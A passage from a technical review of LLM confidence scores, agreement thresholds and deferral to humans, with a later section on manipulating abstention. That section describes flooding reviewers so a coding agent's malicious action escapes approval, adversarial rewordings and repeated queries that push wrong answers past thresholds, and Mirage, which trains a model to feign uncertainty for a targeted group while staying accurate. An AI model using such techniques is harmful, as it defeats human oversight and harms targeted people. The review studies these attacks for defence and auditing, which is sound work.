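3. Fit a rising step function that converts an existing score, such as the average token probability, into the share of matches.
4. In use, generate one response and report the converted score as its confidence.

A single match is weak evidence about one question, so the method averages agreement over many questions with similar scores. If the answers match on 80 of 100 questions with scores near 0.7, the method reports 80% confidence for new answers with that score.

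Another version first trains a small model to predict agreement from either the language model's internal state or, for API users, a separate model's representation of the question and response. All the samples come from an unchanged prompt, so these tests measure self-consistency rather than consistency across rephrasings.

Zollo and colleagues also give a formula that separates what unlabelled data can and can't establish. Let $C$ be the reported confidence, $S$ the true rate at which the model repeats its answer, and $Z$ equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Then

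$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z\mid C]-C\bigr|\le\bigl|\mathbb{E}[S\mid C]-C\bigr|+\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z-S\mid C]\bigr|.$$

The left side is the error in the confidence. The first term on the right is the error in predicting agreement, and the second is the gap between agreement and correctness. Suppose the method reports 80%, and the model repeats those answers 80% of the time, but only 60% are right. Then the first term is zero and the second is 20 points. More unlabelled questions reduce the first term but don't change the second.

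Even the bound on the first term tightens slowly. It shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/6}$, where $n$ is the number of calibration questions, so halving it takes about 64 times as many questions. The bound also assumes that calibration and new questions come from the same distribution.

The experiments used nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the expected calibration error when the unlabelled questions came from the same set as the test questions ("matched") and when they came from a different set ("shifted"). In mathematics, the shift was between GSM8K and PolyMath, which has problems in several languages. The general questions came from SciQ (science), TriviaQA and WebQuestions.

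| Confidence score | Mathematics, matched | Mathematics, shifted | General questions, matched | General questions, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.398 |
| Token probability, corrected by BASC | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| BASC with a learned score | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
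| Agreement among 100 responses | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

The scores in the first two rows and the last row use no calibration questions, so a shift in those questions can't affect them. Under shift, the error of the corrected token probabilities tripled in mathematics, and they became less accurate than the uncorrected ones. The shift affected the learned score less.

Zollo and colleagues also split PolyMath by language, for example into Romance and non-Romance languages, then calibrated on one group and tested on the other. The learned score had an average error of 0.076, compared with 0.135 for token probabilities and 0.175 for stated confidence. A label-free correction can therefore be better than none under a moderate shift, even though its guarantee no longer applies.

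The last row of the table matters most for a threshold on agreement because it measures agreement directly. With 100 responses, little sampling noise remains, yet the calibration error (the root-mean-square gap between agreement and accuracy) was four times as large on general questions as in mathematics. The averages that Zollo and colleagues report for five Qwen3 models on each question set show the same pattern.

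| Question set | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error of agreement | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91 | 0.037 | 0.795 |
| PolyMath | 85 | 0.064 | 0.903 |
| SciQ | 61 | 0.168 | 0.817 |
| TriviaQA | 49 | 0.123 | 0.894 |
| WebQuestions | 38 | 0.204 | 0.718 |

Agreement ranked answers usefully on all five sets. Its AUROC was about the same on TriviaQA and PolyMath, but its calibration error was twice as large on TriviaQA. The same agreement rate can therefore correspond to different chances of being right on different sets, even when the AUROC is similar. More samples would not remove this difference, because it does not come from sampling noise.

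### Rewording within conformal prediction

In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a cut-off when only the wording of the questions changes. They built conformal prediction sets for multiple-choice questions and aimed for 90% of the sets to contain the right answer.

Their method writes six paraphrases of each question and runs the language model on each. A small neural network, trained on labelled questions, converts the model's internal states into a probability for each option. The method averages these probabilities over the six paraphrases and uses a labelled calibration set to determine the cut-off. Of the 10,000 questions in each dataset, they used 4,000 to train the network and 3,000 for calibration.

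For comparison, Xin and colleagues also averaged the language model's own probabilities over the paraphrases, without the trained network. The table gives the share of Qwen3-8B's answer sets that contained the right answer. "Both" means that a language model had reworded the calibration and test questions. "Test only" means that it had reworded only the test questions.

| Question set | Averaged probabilities, both (%) | Averaged probabilities, test only (%) | Full method, test only, main result (%) | Full method, test only, mean of three runs (%) |
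|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 89.8 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 85.5 |
| CosmosQA (reading) | 90.2 | 87.9 | 92.2 | 89.1 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene) | 89.8 | 87.3 | 93.2 | 89.5 |
| HaluDial (choosing a reply) | 91.1 | 86.2 | 95.9 | 87.6 |
| HaluSum (choosing a summary) | 89.7 | 88.2 | 94.2 | 93.1 |

Averaging the model's own probabilities met the target almost exactly when all the questions had been reworded, but fell 2 to 5 points short when only the test questions had. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it fell to 81.8%. When only the test questions had been reworded, averaging over six wordings also did worse than using one wording with the same type of score, at 86.9% compared with 89.6% on average over the five sets.

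The full method did better, but its results vary within the paper. Its MMLU result is 92.1% in the main table, 87.1% in a later comparison and 85.5% in a check averaged over three runs. The last two are below the target, so the method looks less reliable there than in the main table.

Most of the benefit also comes from the trained network rather than from averaging over six wordings. With the network, 90.0% of sets contained the right answer using one wording, and 89.8% did using six. Using six wordings did reduce the average number of options that entered or left a set when its question was reworded, by 15.8%. Without the network, averaging over six wordings increased that number from 0.36 to 0.58 per question.

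The size of the shift in scores was a poor predictor of the shortfall. Rewording changed the distribution of correct answers' scores most on HaluDial, but the shortfall there was only 2.4 points. On MMLU, the distribution changed less than half as much, and the shortfall was 4.5 points. Only answers whose scores cross the cut-off affect the result, so a small shift near the cut-off can cause a larger shortfall than a large shift elsewhere.

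#### What the guarantee leaves out

The usual conformal guarantee applies when the calibration and test questions have gone through the same rewording. When users reword questions after calibration, Xin and colleagues need a further assumption, which they call distributional closedness. Under this assumption, paraphrasing an already reworded question produces the same wordings, with the same probabilities, as paraphrasing the original.

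A rewriter can preserve a question's meaning and still violate this assumption. If a user asks a question in slang, the paraphrases will probably keep some of the slang, so they will differ from paraphrases of a formal version. Xin and colleagues do not show that the assumption holds for an arbitrary outside rewriter, or even for the separate rewriter in their own experiments.

The damage is limited if the assumption about paraphrases is only slightly wrong. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average total variation distance between the two distributions of paraphrases, and $m$ the number of paraphrases. The share of sets containing the right answer changes by at most $m\varepsilon$. With six paraphrases and a distance of 0.02, this allows a drop of 12 points, from 90% to 78%. The bound gets looser with more paraphrases. It covers only rewording, not new topics or harder questions, and it doesn't limit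 the error rate among sets with a single answer.

The method is also slow. On one Nvidia B200 processor, an MMLU question took 1.63 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for a single pass through the model. Across four tests it was 22.7 to 83.4 times slower, and writing the paraphrases took 67% to 97% of the time. The main version needs the model's internal states, so most API customers can't use it.

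### Better ranking without a stable threshold

Agreement often improves the ranking of answers, but these experiments give little reason to think that it makes a threshold more stable. In Zollo and colleagues' tests, agreement among 100 responses had an average AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.655 for token probabilities and 0.635 for stated confidence. Another score can rank answers better than agreement does, as BLIP's confidence did on OK-VQA. Rodriguez and Rohrbach also found that weighting each of five answers by its SIEVES score, a check on the visual evidence, beat a plain majority vote on all three measures in six of seven settings. They point out that such measures test how well a score ranks answers, not whether a threshold keeps its meaning after a shift.

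No one seems to have run the most relevant experiment, which would set a four-of-five agreement threshold for a current model on one set of questions, measure selective risk on another, and compare the result with a threshold on stated confidence using the same amount of compute. SHIFT-JEV checked whether decisions stayed the same when the options were reordered, but combined this check with other signals. Until someone runs this comparison, a developer has no good reason to trust an old agreement threshold on new questions more than any other old threshold.

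A reviewer can detect that a threshold has failed badly by labelling a few answers, though certifying a new threshold would take more labels. Suppose the error rate on answered questions rises from 9% at calibration to 42%, roughly the change from VQAv2 to OK-VQA. If the reviewer checks 20 randomly chosen answers and treats five or more errors as an alarm, the chance of an alarm is about 97% after the shift and 3% before it.

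## When is a consistent answer wrong?

Agreement among a model's answers measures how stable an answer is, and a false answer can be as stable as a true one. If a model's training text repeats a popular myth, every clear rewording of a question about that myth may produce the same wrong answer. A system that defers to a human only when its answers disagree would return that wrong answer every time.

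Errors that recur under every wording limit how low selective risk can go. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 20 of those errors recur this way. These 20 answers have an agreement score of 1, so every threshold accepts them. Even if the system rejects the other 180 wrong answers and accepts all 800 right ones, its selective risk is 20/820, or 2.4%. A stricter threshold that accepts only 500 of the right answers raises this minimum to 20/520, or 3.8%.

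In general, if a model is wrong on a share $e$ of all questions, and a share $f$ of those errors recurs under every wording, then at any threshold $\tau$ that lets the system answer at all,

$$\text{Risk}(\tau)\ge\frac{ef}{ef+1-e}.$$

| Error rate before any deferral (%) | Floor if 10% of errors recur (%) | Floor if 30% recur (%) | Floor if 50% recur (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
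| 20 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 11.1 |
| 50 | 9.1 | 23.1 | 33.3 |

Using more rewordings only helps catch unstable errors that match by luck, so it doesn't lower the floor set by stable errors. If a wrong answer has a 60% chance of recurring on each rewording, it will recur on all five about 8% of the time, but almost never on all of twenty.

Distribution shift can raise the floor even if the share of stable errors stays the same. If 10% of errors are stable, a 5% risk target may be achievable on questions that the model gets wrong 20% of the time. On questions that it gets wrong half the time, the floor is 9.1%, so no agreement threshold can meet the target.

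### How many errors recur?

In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) asked Llama 3 8B each SQuAD question ten times with random sampling. For about 12% of its hallucinations (plausible but false answers), all ten responses were identical. The 12% is a share of all hallucinations, including those in which the model had low confidence. Treating differently worded answers with the same meaning as identical could raise the figure, and rewording the questions could lower it.

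Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, report much higher figures for a narrower class of errors. They put 22,267 factual questions to several models and kept only the wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. They then sampled ten more answers to the unchanged questions at a temperature of 0.7. These confident errors persisted at a rate of 68.4% for Mistral-7B and 72.3% for Qwen3-8B. The paper describes this rate as a share of errors in one place and as a share of repeated samples in another.

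One would expect high persistence from this selection. A four-token answer with an average token probability of 0.95 has an overall probability of $0.95^4$, or 81%, and a temperature of 0.7 raises it further. Confident errors made up only about 11% of Mistral's wrong answers and 13% of Qwen's. If the persistence figures are shares of errors, the persistent ones made up about 7% and 9% of all errors, not far from the 12% on SQuAD. But both models were wrong on about 60% of the questions, so if the persistent errors also remained through every rewording, even these shares would put the floor at about 9% for Mistral and 13% for Qwen.

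Huang and colleagues also tested whether agreement could separate 500 of these confident errors from 500 right answers with equally high probabilities. The AUROC was 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen, close to chance. This suggests that agreement adds little for someone who already has token probabilities and applies a strict threshold to them. The test does not measure how well agreement ranks answers overall, because it leaves out all low-probability answers, where agreement is most useful. In a related test on Llama 3 8B, an agreement rule that kept 97.4% of the right answers removed only 22 of 324 confident errors.

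Post-training, the later training stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, seems to create many of these errors. Mistral-7B made 97 of them before post-training and 1,366 after. Part of the increase came from the prompts' chat format, but three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many as their base versions when the prompts were in a plain format.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides evidence from larger models and varied prompts. In a graduate course, 53 participants wrote their own prompts and sampled 50 answers to each question they tested. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and it was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1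 was consistently wrong for every participant who tested them. A few of the questions may have faulty answer keys, and newer models outperform GPT-4.1.

Some of this agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of questions, and the smaller model's on 35%. Rewording a question without moving its options, as Yang and colleagues did, would not reveal this dependence on position. Shuffling reveals it but also turns some right answers into wrong ones, and the smaller model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%.

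Most errors can still vary from sample to sample, in which case withholding inconsistent answers removes many of them. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested an on-device language model on 103 factual questions. It reports that confident hallucinations fell from 57.3% to 4.9% of all questions when the system withheld answers that varied across five samples. The rule removed 54 of 59 errors, but also 20 of 44 correct answers. The system got 5 of the remaining 29 questions wrong, a selective risk of 17.2%.

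### Prompt multiplicity

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) separate correctness from consistency. They ask each question with several prompts, for example by reordering the answer options. They call it prompt multiplicity when answers to individual questions change with the prompt but overall accuracy barely changes.

One of the paper's multiple-choice questions concerns a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B chose different drugs when the order of the options changed. Its instruction-tuned version chose tetracycline every time, which has known risks in pregnancy. A system using an agreement threshold would defer to a human in the first case but return the second model's answer.

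Accuracy doesn't show how many of a model's wrong answers stay the same when the prompt changes. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B were both right about 35% of the time. Across prompts, the Llama 2 model changed its answer to 61% of the questions and the Llama 3 model to 31%. The Llama 3 model therefore gave the same answer every time to 69% of the questions. Since it was right on only about 35% of all questions, at least about half of those consistent answers were wrong.

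How often errors recur across prompts also depends on the question set. Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, recurred across prompts, while a much larger share of errors on Med-HALT varied from prompt to prompt. A threshold on agreement could therefore work on one set and fail on the other, even if the model is equally accurate on both.

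They conclude that existing hallucination detectors measure consistency, not correctness, after comparing the average scores of four detectors across 16 models on three question sets. The scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, and between right and wrong answers in 6 of 12. The conclusion is too strong for SelfCheck, the detector based on agreement among samples, because its scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers on two of the three sets. On the third, TruthfulQA, none of the four detectors showed a significant difference between right and wrong answers.

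### Right answers that vary

A question with several valid answers can make a model look uncertain when it is right. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of the most common rock in the Earth's crust. Granite is the most common in the continental crust and mafic rock in the oceanic crust, so both answers are acceptable. If a model gives each answer half the time, the four-of-five rule defers the question 81% of the time. Deferral may still be useful here if the human can ask which crust the user meant.

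About 16% of TriviaQA questions are unintentionally ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that uncertainty scores tracked errors closely on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. Training separate error predictors for the two groups improved the results. A shift towards more ambiguous questions could therefore change what an agreement score means, even if the model's knowledge of the subject stays the same.

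Faulty rewordings and faulty matching also lower the scores of right answers, and their effects add up. Suppose a model always gives the right answer, but one rewording in ten changes the question, and the matcher wrongly treats one in ten equivalent answers as different. If these faults are independent and a changed question always gets a different answer, each rewording matches the original answer 81% of the time. The four-of-five rule then defers 24% of these right answers.

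Rewording a question can also create false agreement by removing an ambiguity. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "When did the team win the championship?" If a language model picks a particular team when it rewrites this question, the answering model may give the same year every time. That agreement would show only that the question has a stable answer for that team, not that the user meant that team.

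Chen and colleagues tested this on questions about images. Some of the questions could refer to more than one object, and the task was to detect this ambiguity rather than wrong answers. Small edits to important words gave an AUROC of 0.708. Free paraphrases by a language model gave 0.637, slightly below the 0.644 from resampling the original question. On ambiguous questions, the paraphrases also produced lower measured uncertainty than resampling alone.

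The recommended rules change the text without interpreting it, such as by replacing a word with a dictionary synonym, "who's" with "who is", or "who" with "which person". These rules reached an AUROC of 0.755 on the same questions, compared with 0.715 when a language model made the same edits. But they don't expose every ambiguity. With a larger model, the method missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions, and 69 of those produced at most two different answers, possibly because the model settled on one object regardless of the wording.

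### Asking a second model

A second model may not share a mistake that the first model repeats. Suppose the second model gives the same answer as the first on 90% of the 800 questions the first answered correctly in the first example, and on 5% of its 20 stable errors. Requiring both models to agree would lower the floor from 2.4% to 1/721, or 0.1%. But if the second model repeated 70% of the stable errors, the floor would be 14/734, or 1.9%, and the system would lose 80 right answers for a small gain.

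Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found in *Verify when Uncertain* that comparing a model's answers with those of a second model detected hallucinations better than self-consistency could, sometimes even when the second model was weaker. To save money, their two-stage version consults the second model only when self-consistency is in a middle range. It accepts very consistent answers unchecked, so it misses errors that the first model repeats consistently. A developer who worries mainly about those errors should defer inconsistent answers to a human and use the second model to check consistent ones.

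*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the first model's answer is under the second model. This takes a single pass through the second model, which doesn't have to generate its own answers. The method needs token probabilities only from the second model, so a developer could use an open model to check a closed one. The paper presents this signal as a complement to self-consistency and does not claim that it is always better.

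#### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models frequently chose the same wrong option, especially if they were accurate or came from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

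Models from different companies can make the same confident errors too. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong, while chance would have produced about 5 matches. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched on 6 of the 12 they both got wrong, which was not significantly more than chance. The samples are small, but agreement between models from different companies is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it would be if their errors were independent.

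Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\Pr(\text{both accept})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of them. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open models, using readings of the models' internal states. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal states, that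 share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate second model may therefore help more than one from a different family.

One way to test whether two models share errors, without using labels, is to ask each about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. But the check misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

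Adding more models also helps less than their number suggests. If $k$ models' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which gives 2.18 effective votes. All nine were right on 290 of 1,000 items and wrong on 51. If they gave the same wrong answer on all 51, a unanimous verdict would be wrong 15% of the time.

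Samples from different models still provide more information than repeated samples from one model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. The correlation between errors was 0.906 for two samples from the same model and 0.591 for samples from different models. By the same formula, 30 samples from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates, while 30 from different models are equivalent to 1.65.

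Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often all the models in a pool of up to 67 fail on the same question. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The figure was 7.9% on a set of coding tasks and 12.7% on GPQA questions without answer options. No vote can be right on those questions, because no model gives the right answer. But a system that can defer can send a question to a human when the models give different wrong answers, so only shared wrong answers add to its minimum error rate.

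### Using sources, stated confidence and training

Checking an answer against documents can expose an error that all the models share. Ganesh and colleagues added Wikipedia search to two question sets built from Wikipedia, which is a favourable test. More answers became consistently right, and many errors that had recurred under every prompt now varied, because different wordings retrieved different documents. They treat this variation as a new source of inconsistency, but it could partly benefit a system that defers on disagreement, since varying errors are easier to catch than stable ones.

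Stated confidence can distinguish between answers that all have full agreement. In Ding's test on 50 science questions, however, the advantage of combining the two measures was within the margin of error.

A developer who controls the model can also train it to vary its answers. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models on several wordings of each right answer, then trained them to prefer varied sets of answers over repetitive ones. The answers became more varied in meaning mainly when the models were wrong. Averaged over three question sets, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.712 to 0.761. Ordinary fine-tuning on single answers raised it to 0.736, so only about half of the gain came from the added variety.

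Huang and colleagues instead limit how strongly preference training can favour one answer over another. With standard training, Mistral-7B made 1,630 confident errors after one pass through the training data and 2,409 after eight. With the limit, it made 2.4% fewer after one pass and 35.3% fewer after eight, though that still left 1,559. Most of the difference after eight passes came from avoiding the increase seen under standard training.

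## Can someone manipulate when a system abstains?

People can also cause errors and deferrals on purpose. A fraudster may want a wrong answer to get a confidence score high enough that no human checks it. Another attacker may want the system to defer so often that reviewers are too busy or tired to notice one bad case. The organization that runs the system may also lower the system's confidence for certain people, then give "uncertainty" as the reason for not serving them.

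### Making wrong answers look certain

Bakman and colleagues also tested whether changes to the prompt make confidence scores worse at ranking answers. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and GSM8K. In one test they put a chat history of three questions and answers before each question, and in another they added one or two random typing errors. Neither change did much harm to most scores. The main exception was a score based on the model's internal attention patterns, which got worse when there was chat history.

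Bakman and colleagues also added an instruction to answer confidently and without hesitation. For GPT-4o-mini, a language model rewrote this instruction over 15 rounds, and they kept the version that most damaged three scores on 150 trivia questions. The instruction made many scores worse at ranking answers, especially GPT-4o-mini's probability-based scores. Scores based on agreement among answers worsened less, although two of the three scores used to choose the instruction were of this kind.

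This is weaker evidence for agreement than it seems, because the search focused on wording that urges confidence. A model can state the same answers more emphatically without repeating them more consistently. An attacker targeting agreement would look for a question that leads the model to the same wrong answer every time. The tests also measured only ranking, so they don't show how many wrong answers would pass a fixed threshold.

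An attacker who writes the question also has some control over its rewordings. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) searches for fluent rewordings that keep a question's meaning but make a model's answer unfaithful to the text it was given. If a system generates its own rewordings from one of these, they may keep whatever misled the model. The wrong answer could then be as stable as the hallucinations Li and colleagues found repeated in all ten samples. An attacker could also choose a wording that violates the assumption about paraphrases that Xin and colleagues' guarantee depends on.

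An attacker can also get a wrong answer through by repeating the question. As calculated earlier, a wrong answer with a true agreement of 0.6 passes the four-of-five rule 34% of the time. If the system writes new rewordings for each request, an attacker who submits the question five times has an 87% chance of getting the answer through at least once. Storing the first decision would stop exact repeats, but not slightly different versions of the question. There seems to be no published test of an attacker who optimizes directly against rephrasing consistency.

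### Forcing the system to defer

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) is the most detailed study of attacks on the confidence a model states in its answers. The attacks made small edits to questions and kept those that lowered the stated confidence, reducing average confidence by up to 30%. They require only the model's text output, so an API user could carry them out.

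One attack replaced, swapped or removed words at random. It lowered confidence on 42.5% of questions, by 17.6 percentage points where it succeeded. These figures are averages over Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, three question sets and four ways of asking for confidence. The attack also changed the model's answer on 42% of the questions it had originally answered correctly and 74% of those it had answered incorrectly, though removing words may sometimes have changed the question's meaning.

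Averaging confidence over several sampled answers did not stop the attack from lowering it. On TruthfulQA, the attack lowered Llama's confidence on 19% of questions when the model answered once, and on 67% when Obadinma and Zhu averaged the confidence of several answers. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because sampled confidence varies between attempts and the attack keeps any attempt that lowers it. Obadinma and Zhu found that common defences were mostly ineffective or made things worse. The models they tested are old, and a fall in average confidence doesn't show how many more cases a system would defer at a particular threshold.

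#### Sending cases to the wrong expert

If a system can defer to several experts, an attacker can also try to influence which one gets the case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a specialist who earns a fee for each case and has an accomplice who steers cases to them. The attack alters the input too slightly for anyone to notice, but enough to change the output of the router, the model that chooses who decides. In the experiments, these alterations affected only the router, not the experts' answers.

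The defence, SARD, trains the router to keep its choices stable. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\text{loss}=\text{routing loss}+\nu\max_{x'}\bigl\lVert\Delta(x')-\Delta(x)\bigr\rVert.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ contains the differences between the router's scores for the available decision-makers, $x'$ ranges over all sufficiently small changes to the input $x$, and $\nu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives the whole system's accuracy on CIFAR-100, with three simulated experts, one of them weak.

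| Router | No attack (%) | Attack that misroutes cases (%) | Attack that sends cases to the weak expert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.8 | 17.2 | 13.4 |
| SARD | 67.0 | 49.8 | 64.8 |

SARD loses 5.8 points when nobody attacks. Against the misrouting attack, it raises overall accuracy only if more than about 15% of inputs are attacks. A system that rarely faces attacks would lose accuracy on average, although the protection could still be worthwhile if a few successful attacks would do serious harm. Montreuil and colleagues did not test text questions or real human experts.

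### Overloading the reviewers

An attacker can also use up reviewers' time without changing anyone else's cases. Suppose the clinic with 200 daily review slots normally defers 200 scans a day, and someone submits another 200 meaningless scans that the system also defers. If doctors review the scans in random order, about half of the genuine ones go unreviewed that day.

Tired reviewers may also approve things they should reject. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this for a coding agent whose risky actions need human approval. A language model scores the risk of each action, and actions above a threshold go to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 reviews, then becomes less reliable. On review number $\ell$, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

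$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\max(0,\ell-25)\bigr).$$

The attacker hides one malicious action behind a series of harmless ones. With a cautious threshold that sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions produce 44 reviews. The malicious action is the 45th review, and the reviewer misses it 40% of the time. With a looser threshold that sends 26%, the same 50 actions produce only 13 reviews, and the reviewer still catches the attack. The attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to make mistakes, and with about 250, the attack succeeds 80% of the time under this threshold too.

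In practice, a looser threshold lets more dangerous actions through without review. This comparison doesn't capture that, because the simulated malicious action always reaches the reviewer. A separate simulation counted both the dangerous actions that skipped review and those the reviewer missed. Reviewing every action let 57% of dangerous actions through, while the best policy reviewed 64% of actions and let 42% of dangerous ones through. Turan used only 125 actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge.

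The simulation's formula assumes that reviewers get worse after 25 cases, so it should be expected to show that too many reviews reduce safety. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study of real reviewers. Limiting the number of approval requests can help, but in simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), it only reduced the success rate of flooding from 100% to between 45% and 60%. A separate quota for each customer could stop one account from filling the queue, but not an attacker with many accounts.

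### Using uncertainty as a pretext

A lender that wants to avoid lending to a certain group could classify their applications as "uncertain" and send them through a review so slow or demanding that many applicants give up. Rejecting them outright could attract a regulator's attention. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows how to build a model that classifies applications this way and how an auditor might detect it. The paper contrasts this with an attack described by Lorenz and colleagues (2023), in which an outsider corrupts the training data so that many inputs trigger a costly fallback to humans.

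Their method, called Mirage, continues training a finished model with a different goal for the targeted group. For everyone else, it uses the ordinary loss. Within the group, it trains the model towards these probabilities, where $y$ is the right label and $C$ the number of labels:

$$t(\ell)=\begin{cases}\varepsilon+\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C}&\text{if }\ell=y,\\[2mm]\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

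With two labels, "will repay" and "won't repay", and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the right label gets 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. The model still chooses the right label, so its accuracy doesn't change, but with a threshold of 0.8 the system defers everyone in the group.

The table shows results on two sets of personal records and two sets of images. The targeted groups were applicants under 35 with low credit scores seeking home-improvement loans, married people in professional jobs, pictures of willows, and photographs of white men.

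| Task | Group's share of the data (%) | Accuracy in the group, before and after (%) | Calibration error, before and after | Gap at the targeted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 2.2 | 93.6, 93.7 | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Income | 8.4 | 76.3, 76.3 | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.092 |
| Object type | 1.0 | 92.0, 92.2 | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.585 |
| Age | 22.9 | 61.7, 61.8 | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.329 |

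An accuracy audit would find nothing wrong, but the model is now underconfident. Its confidence in its predictions for the targeted loan applicants is about 0.6, yet about 94% of those predictions are right, a gap of 34 points. The gap in the table is smaller because it also includes other applicants for whom the model's confidence is near 0.6 for legitimate reasons. If there were two such applicants for each targeted one, and the model were right about 60% of them, the combined gap would be 11 points, about what Rabanser and colleagues measured.

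The overall calibration error is less specific evidence, because the extra training must have changed the model's confidence on other images too. Changing the confidence of 1% of images can raise this error by at most 0.02, but for object types it rose by 0.116.

A lender could hide the manipulation better by lowering confidence less. With $\varepsilon=0.8$, the gap for loan repayment falls from 0.114 to 0.042. But the group's confidence is then about 0.9 and overlaps much more with everyone else's, so no threshold cleanly separates the two. With $\varepsilon=0$, the model's accuracy on the group falls to 51%, which an ordinary accuracy check would detect.

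#### Checking a secret model

The auditor needs the model's true confidence scores, but the lender may refuse to reveal the model and could report false scores. Confidential Guardian solves this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It works as follows:

1. The lender commits to a model, which fixes its weights without showing them.
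2. The auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes.
3. The lender proves that the probabilities for each case came from the committed model.
4. The proof sorts the cases into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers.
5. The auditor learns only whether every gap is within an agreed tolerance.

The calibration check reveals the false uncertainty. Proving that the model ran correctly would not be enough, because a manipulated model also runs correctly. The audit covers only the committed model, so the lender would still have to prove that it uses the same model for real applicants.

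For the loan model, the proof takes 0.42 seconds per reference case, or about an hour for the 9,000 cases in the test set. For the age model, Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds per photograph, or 18 days for the 4,741 test photographs on the laptop used for the benchmarks. They suggest distributing the work or using fewer reference cases, but fewer cases also make the gaps noisier. With 100 cases in a bin and a true accuracy of 60%, even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap of more than 3 points about half the time.

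#### When the reference data miss the group

The audit works only if the reference data include enough people from the targeted group. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the group from the reference data, the manipulation became harder to detect on every dataset. If the auditor's data contain 20 legitimately uncertain applicants for each targeted one, instead of two, the gap shrinks from 11 points to 1.6, which would pass with a tolerance of 3 points. A lender that supplies the reference data could leave the group out deliberately.

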